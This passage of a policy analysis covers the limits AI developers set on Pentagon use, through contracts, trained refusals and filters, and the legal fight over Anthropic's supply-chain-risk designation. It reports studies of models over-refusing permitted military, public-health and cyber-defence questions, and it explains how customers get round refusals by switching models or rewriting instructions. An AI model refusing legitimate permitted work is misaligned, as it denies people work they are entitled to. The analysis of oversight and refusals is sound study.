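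OpenAI's February terms would probably allow the search. If the lawyers are right, it complies with the Fourth Amendment, and an approved procedure with a written purpose is arguably not "unconstrained". The March terms protect the phones' owners much better because they expressly mention commercially acquired data. They also cover "identifiable" information, which makes it harder to argue that device numbers without names are excluded.

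The office could still reply that it was looking for foreign spies and did not deliberately track Americans. That reply is fairly strong for the first search but much weaker for the list, because most of the 600 owners are probably Americans and the system worked out where each of them lives. If the office then asked the system to follow ten named Americans for another month, the March terms would clearly prohibit it, unless the opening words about applicable law cancel the prohibition whenever the lawyers approve.

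| Terms | Who defines the limit | Who decides on a breach | What follows | The location search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimbus-style | The buyer and its own law | The buyer | Penalties for a supplier that cuts off service | Allowed |
| Anthropic's prohibition | The contract, regardless of the law | Either side can claim a breach | Complaint, or an end to supply | Very probably forbidden |
| OpenAI, February | Existing law and policy | In practice, the Pentagon first | Dispute or termination | Probably allowed |
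| OpenAI, March | Existing law, plus a ban on intentional surveillance | In practice, the Pentagon first | Dispute or termination | Disputed, though forbidden for named Americans on the better reading |

If the Defense Intelligence Agency itself were conducting the search, the Pentagon's assurance about its intelligence agencies should rule out any use of OpenAI's services. This is the easiest of the March changes to apply, because it depends on who is using the services rather than on what anyone intended.

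### Why the remedy comes late

The location search might take an afternoon in March. An employee might tell a journalist about it in July, the company might complain in August, and the Pentagon's lawyers might reply in October that the search was lawful. Under ordinary procurement law, a contractor that disagrees must usually keep supplying the service while it pursues a claim. Tillipman writes that the remedy is normally money and that the process can take months or years.

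Money is a poor remedy here. The supplier may have been paid for every request, so it has lost little that a court could compensate, apart from some damage to its reputation. The 600 phone owners have lost their privacy, but they are not parties to the contract and may never learn that it exists.

The law that normally governs disputes over government contracts does not cover the Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI companies, so the remedies are those the two sides wrote into the agreements. A company with enough bargaining power could ask for an independent referee who must rule within a week, but the published terms include no such provision.

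OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement after a breach. Termination would not undo the breach, and it would also withdraw the model from offices using it for permitted work, such as translating repair manuals. The government might also prevent a supplier from withdrawing its model. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use its powers to keep Claude in service if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

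To apply a use restriction, a supplier also has to know how its tools were used. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." That is a reasonable description of a supplier's role, since few people would want a software company to approve air strikes. But it means a disagreement about what a contract clause allows will normally begin after the operation.

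A contract could move the check earlier. Tillipman suggests that it could require a set procedure whenever Americans' data appears in the system's output. For example, a search that returned more than 100 people in the United States might pause until a lawyer outside the office approved it. The Pentagon would keep the final decision, so the company would have no veto, and there would be a record of who approved the search and why. The procedure would need an emergency exception, and somebody would have to keep that exception from becoming routine.

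### When an integrator holds the contract

The answer for the 600 phones can change again if the office gets the model through an integrator. According to the district court, the Pentagon's "platform partners" agreed to Anthropic's special usage policy. Anthropic's limits on those deployments therefore applied to military users through another company's promises.

Suppose a developer's direct contract with the Pentagon contains OpenAI's March language, including the ban on tracking Americans through purchased data. A Pentagon office uses an integrator's mapping application, which reaches the same model through the integrator's own commercial account. The agreement for that account forbids only illegal uses, so the ban may not apply to what the office does with the application. To prevent this, the developer would have to put the same restriction in both contracts.

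The developer's terms can also be stricter than the government's contract. If the developer's agreement with the integrator prohibits all location tracking, but the integrator has promised the Pentagon "any lawful use", the office is within its rights when it runs the search, but the integrator has broken its agreement with the developer. The developer can bring a claim against the integrator or cut off the application, which would also cut off perhaps thirty other customers. An integrator that foresees this has a good reason to choose a developer with fewer conditions.

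The Pentagon tried to avoid such conflicts by demanding that Anthropic extend "all lawful uses" to contractors and subcontractors. On the civilian side, GSA finalized its AI clause in October 2026. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, and contractors must pass it on to subcontractors that develop or operate the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

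Officials may not know which terms apply further down the supply chain. The October templates on "truth-seeking" AI came with a warning that the information available depends on the contractor's role and its relationship with the developer, and that companies closer to the developer generally have more. Harper reported this about a model's neutrality, but it probably applies equally to restrictions on use. Warren asked Hegseth for the Pentagon's contracts with eight companies, not including Palantir. To learn what limits applied to a search in Palantir's software, she would also need Palantir's contract with whichever developer supplied the model.

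## Whether the model itself can refuse

A developer may have no contract with the office that uses its model and no way to see what that office asks. It can still try to limit the use in advance by training the model to refuse some requests. An analyst who makes such a request gets no answer, even if her lawyers and her contract allow the request.

### Where a refusal comes from

If an officer uses an integrator's application to ask a language model which of six houses a drone should strike first, the model may decline because of its training. Late in development, the developer trains the model on many sample requests paired with good replies. Some of those replies are refusals, so the model tends to decline new requests that resemble the refused ones. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

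The integrator's standing instructions can also cause a refusal, for example by restricting the model to questions about logistics. Other instructions can make a refusal less likely, such as a statement that the model's users are intelligence analysts authorised to discuss weapons. The developer's training determines how far such instructions can change the model's behaviour.

A separate filter may also block the request on its way to the model or the answer on its way back. The filter is usually a smaller program that scores text for a subject such as violence. If it blocks everything above 0.8 and the officer's request scores 0.93, the officer sees a standard notice or a blank reply. Developers call the filters, monitoring and access limits around a model its "safety stack".

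The officer may not be able to tell whether a filter, the integrator's instructions or the model's training stopped the request, but these take very different amounts of work to change. An engineer can move a filter's threshold in minutes, and an integrator can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. The developer normally has to produce a new version of the model to change what it learned in training.

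Who can make these changes depends on where the model runs:

| | Shared commercial cloud | Government cloud | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, sometimes with a special version | Developer, until it delivers the copy |
| Standing instructions | Integrator or customer | Integrator or customer | Integrator or customer |
| Filters | Developer and host | Depends on the contract | Customer, with whatever the supplier delivered |

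Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly opposite arrangements for the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov has only its risk-score monitor, which cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it also has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). That leaves training as the only one of the three layers that still reflects the developer's choices. Anthropic cannot itself correct the deployed copy if it later finds that the model refuses too much or too little.

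OpenAI keeps its model for the Pentagon's classified work in the cloud, where it says it runs the safety stack and can update the filters. It can therefore tighten a limit after deployment, or loosen one that interferes with legitimate work.

### The case for relying on refusals

Refusals avoid several weaknesses of contracts. In the earlier example of the three billion location records, the dispute came months after the search. A refusal would have prevented the list of suspects from being produced, without needing a judge, a leak to a journalist or a supplier willing to lose a customer. Trained refusals also stay with the model when an integrator builds it into another product, even if the integrator's contract omits the developer's restrictions.

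There is some evidence that refusals carry over in this way. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for the military. The company trained OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-20b on military subjects, then put 221 military questions to both the original and the adapted version. Each answered 3.0% of the questions, so the added training had not reduced refusals.

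But another EdgeRunner model, built on one from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7%. An integrator that finds one model too cautious can start from another, so the refusals a developer builds into its model limit only the products that contain it, and customers can still choose a different product. Filters and standing instructions do not carry over to a new system unless somebody sets them up again there.

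A model's refusals can limit its use without a court to enforce them, but only while the developer is free to keep them. A government can negotiate to have them removed, as the Pentagon has done, or prohibit them in a standard contract clause, as GSA proposed in March 2026.

Refusals can prevent harm only if the model or filter recognises a harmful request when it arrives, and it often can't do so for the office tasks covered by a general infrastructure contract.

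### The same sentence in a hospital and an intelligence unit

Suppose a hospital receives a voicemail in a language none of its staff speak. The caller says his brother will cross the bridge at six and bring what she asked for. A nurse asks a language model to translate it because a patient is waiting for her medicine. The invented ministry's intelligence directorate intercepts a call with the same words and also asks the model to translate it. Because the requests are identical, the model has to translate both or refuse both. The developer trains it to translate because nearly all its customers are more like the hospital.

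Standing instructions could include where the model is being used, but the customer or its integrator writes them. The directorate could truthfully state in them that its users are authorised intelligence analysts, and a model that a developer had adapted for government work would probably treat that as a reason to help.

The number of calls would be a better clue than their wording, but an integrator's application typically sends each call separately, so no single call shows the model that there were 20,000 that day. An AI agent running the whole job would handle the full archive, so it would have more evidence and could be trained to stop and ask about it. That would be an improvement only for customers who hand the whole job to an agent, and a short program that sends the model one call at a time does the same work.

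Even an obvious purpose may not settle whether the model should help. When the directorate's analyst asks for calls scored by how likely the speakers are to be planning an attack, the request is clearly for surveillance, but police with a court order would ask for the same thing to prevent a bombing. The model cannot check whether there is a court order, so it cannot refuse a directorate that is listening to an entire city without also blocking the lawful search.

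Many services in a cloud contract never refuse a request. Storage holds whatever the customer puts in it, a transcription service turns speech into text regardless of its content, and a search tool returns whatever matches. In the directorate's chain from recordings to a ranked list, a model's refusal to rank would stop only the last step, and analysts could still search 1,000 hours of new speech every day. Unit 8200's archive on Microsoft's servers mainly stored audio, so a language model that refused more requests would have made very little difference to it.

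Models also tend to refuse requests that contain alarming words. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, studied requests from people defending computer systems against attack. The models refused 12.2% of the conversations outright. They refused 43.8% of those about making systems harder to break into and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs, which involves few words that sound like an attack. Since all the requests came from defenders, purpose cannot explain the difference.

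A surveillance system benefits from the same pattern. The request "Summarise these forty calls and list who travels with whom" contains nothing alarming, and a travel agent might ask for something similar. A soldier's question about how a roadside bomb works sounds much worse, even if she wants to avoid one.

### Refusals on legitimate military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues tried to measure this second problem. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the 221 questions without help from AI. They chose questions that soldiers often ask and that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model classified the replies containing such phrases as refusals, evasive answers or admissions of ignorance. The researchers counted blank replies separately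 because they assumed these came from filters, which are easier to remove.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

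DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate of the public models and GPT-5 Nano the lowest. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning off and 16.6% with it on, so an administrator who turned on reasoning to improve the model's answers might cause it to answer far fewer questions.

The veterans picked questions that were likely to be refused, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate does not apply to everything soldiers ask. A clerk who uses ChatGPT to fill in travel forms would rarely meet a refusal. EdgeRunner sells an alternative to the models it tested. US military staff can ask to audit the questions, but EdgeRunner otherwise keeps them private on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot judge whether a particular refusal was unreasonable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced many of them.

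A very different test produced almost no refusals. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions from US military texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. One asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions. The model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused nine questions (1.7%). Most of the models refused none.

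Two models appear in both studies. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the Virginia Tech questions, while DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% and 1.3%, respectively. Much of the gap must come from the questions. The Virginia Tech researchers reviewed theirs by hand to avoid violent content, and a model only had to choose A, B or C. The veterans wrote open questions that they expected to cause trouble. A single refusal rate can't describe how a model behaves in military work, and a buyer who quotes one should be able to show the questions used to measure it.

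Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter, because they tend to concern serious subjects such as when troops may open fire or how to treat detainees. An officer who gets no answer has to work without the help she was relying on. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals.

Wrong answers were much more common in their test, however. Average accuracy ranged from 95.4% to 81.1%, so even the best models failed on roughly one question in twenty. After a refusal, the officer at least knows she needs to ask someone else. She may not notice a confident mistake about how many civilian deaths the law permits, and a model that never refuses could make more such mistakes.

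Customers can also find many bad refusals before they deploy a model. Anthropic pointed out in its court filing that the Pentagon can test models first. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous germs resemble requests for biological weapons. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against Anthropic. The district court found that the company had worked promptly with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied. Unlike a public health agency, a patrol under fire cannot wait days for such a fix, so the military has to test models before deploying them.

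### What suppliers changed for the Pentagon

Developers have responded to such complaints with special versions of their models and looser limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as the company's other models. Both statements can be true, because a model can summarize a secret report for an intelligence analyst with the right clearance and still refuse to design a nerve agent.

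Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" and removed some model-level restrictions. OpenAI also accepted the phrase for GenAI.mil, but offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so it could still refuse some lawful requests. Albergotti drew on people briefed on the matter, and the companies did not immediately respond. His article does not identify the restrictions that Google and xAI removed, which might have been anything from a ban on discussing explosives to a limit on surveillance.

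OpenAI's later deal for classified networks covers a separate deployment. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack there and is not providing models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. It also says other AI companies have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and rely mainly on usage policies. That description partly fits Claude Gov, though OpenAI names no company and was defending a contract it had just taken while a competitor lost its own.

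OpenAI also claims that its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines, partly through filters that it runs and updates. This is plausible for a request to direct a weapon, which would be hard to disguise as office work, but much less plausible for surveillance, because a filter, like the model, cannot check the legal basis of a search. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about the legal basis, but how much that helps depends on whether the Pentagon has to answer them.

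### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept's freedom-of-information lawsuit over military AI contracts uncovered a version of amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined in the amendment as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't explain which requests these models should stop refusing, because the Pentagon either removed the explanation or never included one.

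OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording is in their contract. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's denial is slightly narrower because it does not cover contracts that are no longer active.

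There are reasons to doubt these denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and the Pentagon marked none of those it released as a draft. A separate paper signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer who had confirmed the document and then backtracked said days later that it was not the final version, and promised to send the correct one.

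None of this settles the matter. The signature of 6 February shows that the two sides agreed on some version of P00003, but a draft and a final text can carry the same number, and agencies also release the wrong files by mistake. The correct version would answer the question, but the Pentagon had not supplied it when The Intercept published. In the amendment of 27 February for classified networks, the government has blacked out everything in the section on Mission Models except the heading. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.

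By every account, including OpenAI's own, the Pentagon wanted the phrase; OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it. There is no proof that OpenAI ever accepted it, and the company's denial is direct enough that it would suffer badly if the final text contradicted it.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something more modest, such as a model that no longer refuses to answer a medic's question about blast wounds. Both meanings fit the phrase equally well. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, of which 990 are permitted and 10 are forbidden. One version refuses ten permitted requests and nine forbidden ones, for a refusal rate of 1.9%. Another refuses nothing, for a rate of 0%. The first version is clearly better, but the second more closely meets a contract requirement for minimal refusals.

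A better clause would set a maximum rate at which the model may refuse permitted requests and a minimum rate at which it must refuse forbidden ones. Johns and colleagues recommend something similar, training a model to distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones. The buyer and the developer would then have to agree on what is forbidden, which the Pentagon and Anthropic could not do.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

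A filter could block an officer's request for OpenAI's model to find the weak points in an enemy's air defences, even if the Pentagon's lawyers consider the request lawful. The Pentagon's contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filter.

Jessica Tillipman concludes in Washington Technology that which provision would prevail depends on contract language that OpenAI has not published. The published language makes lawful use subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its filters are among these protocols. The Pentagon could reply that the phrase means the military's own procedures, and that a filter a company can change overnight is not well established.

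Google's agreement for classified work appears to give the government control over whether the model can refuse. Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to the contract wording reported by 9to5Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this promise with OpenAI's claim to full discretion. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

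*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, interprets Google's terms as requiring it to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found no such requirement in OpenAI's public terms, but warned that unpublished parts might undermine OpenAI's assurances. The reported words "settings and filters" in Google's terms do not clearly require it to retrain Gemini, so a refusal that comes from training might remain until the next version.

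Until such a dispute is resolved, the party that operates the filter decides, so a block in OpenAI's cloud stays until OpenAI lifts it. Tillipman notes the irony that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms because it did not want a private company constraining the military, then signed a deal that seems to give OpenAI considerable control over how the system works in practice. OpenAI's filter can stop a forbidden use, while Anthropic could only have complained about one. The filter can also stop some uses that nobody meant to forbid.

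But the officer may not have to wait for the lawyers. If the same system offers another supplier's model, such as Gemini, she can ask that model instead.

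## Whether one capability can be withdrawn from a running system

If contract terms and filters fail to prevent a use, the supplier can still try to withdraw a product that is already in use. The customer may want the withdrawal as much as the supplier does. Shutting down everything at once is fairly simple, but removing one AI function is harder when people rely on the system every day and the rest has to keep running.

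| Form of withdrawal | Who can do it | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | Either side, as far as the terms allow | The duty to supply, though installed software may keep running |
| Closing an account | The cloud host, the seller or the customer | Every service in the account |
| Disabling one function | The host, if the service runs on its machines, or the customer's administrator | One service, such as translation |
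| Replacing a model inside another firm's product | The integrator, with the customer's approval | The old model, once a new one works in its place |

When Microsoft acted against Unit 8200, it disabled particular services and left most of the Israeli military's accounts unchanged. It could do this because the services ran on its own machines. A developer cannot remotely disable a model that runs on a closed network. If it ends the contract, the copy remains usable until someone on site deletes it.

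Replacing a model takes the most work. Suppose the invented ministry wants a different language model to rank its intercepted calls. The integrator can connect the application to the new model in an afternoon. But its engineers wrote the standing instructions for the old model, and the new one may score the same call differently. They run both models on last month's calls and find that the two top-20 lists have only 14 entries in common. Six callers whom the directorate was watching have dropped out of the top 20, and six others have replaced them. Someone who speaks the language now has to work out which ranking is right.

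### How Claude got into Maven

The Pentagon faced this problem on a much larger scale with Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and the Claude Gov models since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

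Anthropic's part in each deployment was small. It delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon tested the model on requests that imitated real work, and compared its answers with those of people and other models. If the provider and the Pentagon approved the model, the contractor put it into service. The installed copy then stayed the same, and Anthropic could improve it only by training a new model and sending that through the same tests.

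Palantir's Maven, which supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code, according to Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). If Palantir replaced the model, it might also have to rewrite or retest each of these.

The United States was at war with Iran when the designation became public on 5 March 2026. That day, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the military was still relying on Anthropic's technology for operations there. Reuters thought the military was probably using Claude to analyse intelligence and help plan operations. Neither this account nor the earlier NOTUS report of 1,000 attacks in a day establishes what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

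### Six months to remove it

At his meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth threatened two nearly opposite actions if Anthropic refused his terms. He would either exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which meant supplying the armed forces during a war.

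Civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its AI site and its purchasing schedule that evening, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left on its systems by the end of the following week. Most of these agencies only had to close accounts or block a website. Even so, the health department asked its staff on 2 March to identify what depended on Claude and what might replace it, which suggests it did not already have a list.

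On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memorandum giving the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and extending the ban to contractors' work for the department. The deadline passed on 1 September. A preliminary injunction in late March suspended some of the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

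On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said Maven had switched months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The Pentagon had therefore narrowly missed its own deadline. Michael did not say what the 90% measured. The remaining work could be mostly in a few difficult systems if he was counting users, or could include some of the busiest systems if he was counting systems.

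It is unclear whether the remaining tenth moved by the end of September. The government did not give up Anthropic's technology altogether. In April, according to news reports that the district court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

### Finding Claude inside other software

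The Pentagon could at least order its own offices to look for Claude. Contractors first had to work out which uses counted, then find Claude in products they had bought from others.

Hegseth's announcement covered "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude to answer letters in its ferry business. Amodei argued that the formal designation applied only to Claude's use in Pentagon contracts. Reuters reported that Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and that the company kept Claude available in its office software and developer tools for every customer except the Pentagon. A supplier can exclude one customer fairly easily if it runs the service itself and can tell its customers apart.

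It is harder for a firm further down the chain. Suppose a company sells the Army a program that plans vehicle repairs. It would have to look in at least four places:

- **Its own code.** The company can search for requests to Anthropic and check its bills, which might take a day.
- **Its cloud account.** If the company uses Amazon's Bedrock, the bill may come from Amazon, and somebody has to check which models the programmers selected.
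- **Its suppliers.** If the program contains 30 purchased components, and each of those suppliers has ten of its own, the company needs answers from 330 firms.
- **Its programmers' past work.** Some of them may have used Claude to write parts of the program. The finished code no longer contacts Claude, so there is nothing to switch off.

The last case especially worried industry. Trade associations told the district court that their members faced a "compliance crisis with no clear guidance" when work done with Anthropic's help was embedded in their products. Some members expected to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Hegseth used two statutes, and the rules for one of them exempt equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". That exemption probably covers an office chatbot, but it does not settle whether a contractor must rewrite code that Claude helped to produce.

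A company that cannot easily prove a product is absent from one contract may find it cheaper to drop the product everywhere. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. After the appeals court ruling in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

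### When the supplier wants to leave

The Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The case still gives a rough idea of how long replacement takes. The Pentagon needed more than six months, even though it had strong incentives to hurry, full authority over its own systems, a cooperative supplier and several competitors ready to take over. A supplier trying to withdraw its model from a reluctant customer's systems would be unlikely to do it faster.

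The case does not show that a supplier could force a removal. Anthropic could not shut down an installed copy. Its agreement for Maven was with a contractor, so it would have had to break or end that agreement first. The government had also already threatened to compel supply.

Google's case is closer to that of a supplier leaving. It had a contract to identify cars, buildings and people in drone footage under Project Maven, the programme that Palantir's platform is named after. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Google refused, and that it probably had no right to cancel. It finished the work and did not seek another contract.

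Trope gives two reasons why a contractor in that position keeps working. A standard clause in defence contracts requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until any dispute is resolved, so stopping work would probably be a serious breach even if the government had breached first. Officials also record each contractor's performance and consult those records when they award later contracts. A commercial customer seldom has either advantage. The clause may not apply to the Pentagon's prototype agreements, but it would cover many of the larger contracts through which a model reaches its users.

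A supplier can therefore usually leave when its contract ends, as Google did. Leaving keeps it out of further work it objects to and may protect its reputation, but does little for people whose calls the customer is ranking in the meantime.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic simultaneously under section 3252 of the defence title of the US Code, which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national security systems, and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company must challenge a decision under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

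Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that these words describe covert acts and do not fit a company that argues openly about contract terms. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic had no access to installed models, government lawyers argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it.

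She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the assessment instead. The day after the designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She held that the measures were retaliation for protected speech, that the company was entitled to notice and a hearing, that the designation broke administrative law, and that nine agencies had acted without legal authority when they cut ties. She rejected the fifth, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business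 with Anthropic. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon may still choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September, when Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 act. That act's list of dangers is similar to section 3252's but ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The manipulation must serve to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how a product works.

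The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their plain dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To "manipulate" is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is to "decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the judges considered what Anthropic does rather than why. CCIA, an association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court and is critical of the ruling.

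Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. Her reading fits the surrounding terms, because in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, "manipulate" would ordinarily mean something similar. The best argument for the majority is the practical one that a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether the supplier is a foreign spy or a principled American company.

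| Issue | Northern District of California, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it did nothing covert | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, promptly, with a chance to respond |
| How much did the judges defer on security? | Some, but they needed a real basis for the risk | Heavily |
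| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The dates are not in dispute, despite the disagreement over notice. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic is protected from Trump's order to civilian agencies and from Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. The Pentagon can still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, which mattered most for Maven.

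Both rulings may still change. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was on hold while the courts waited for the Washington decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the congressional record supports a narrower reading than the dictionary does. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this case too, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

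### A filter as a supply-chain risk

For now, the majority's definitions apply to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon, including those that enforce their limits with software. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed out that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin, however, had found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two prohibitions. Both findings can be correct, because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests before delivering it and still be unable to detect or stop a breach of contract afterwards.

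The definitions fit OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI says it runs the filters itself. Using a filter to block an officer's request means declining to allow something, and adjusting the filter means operating or controlling the system. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Anthropic was willing to enforce such limits but mostly unable to, while OpenAI says it is both willing and able.

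This does not make OpenAI's filters unlawful. The Pentagon agreed to them, and the Secretary can exclude a product only after concluding that it endangers national security. But the definition no longer restrains him much, since it is broad enough to cover a login screen that denies someone access. A supplier's main protection is now the Secretary's own judgement, which the majority reviewed with considerable deference.

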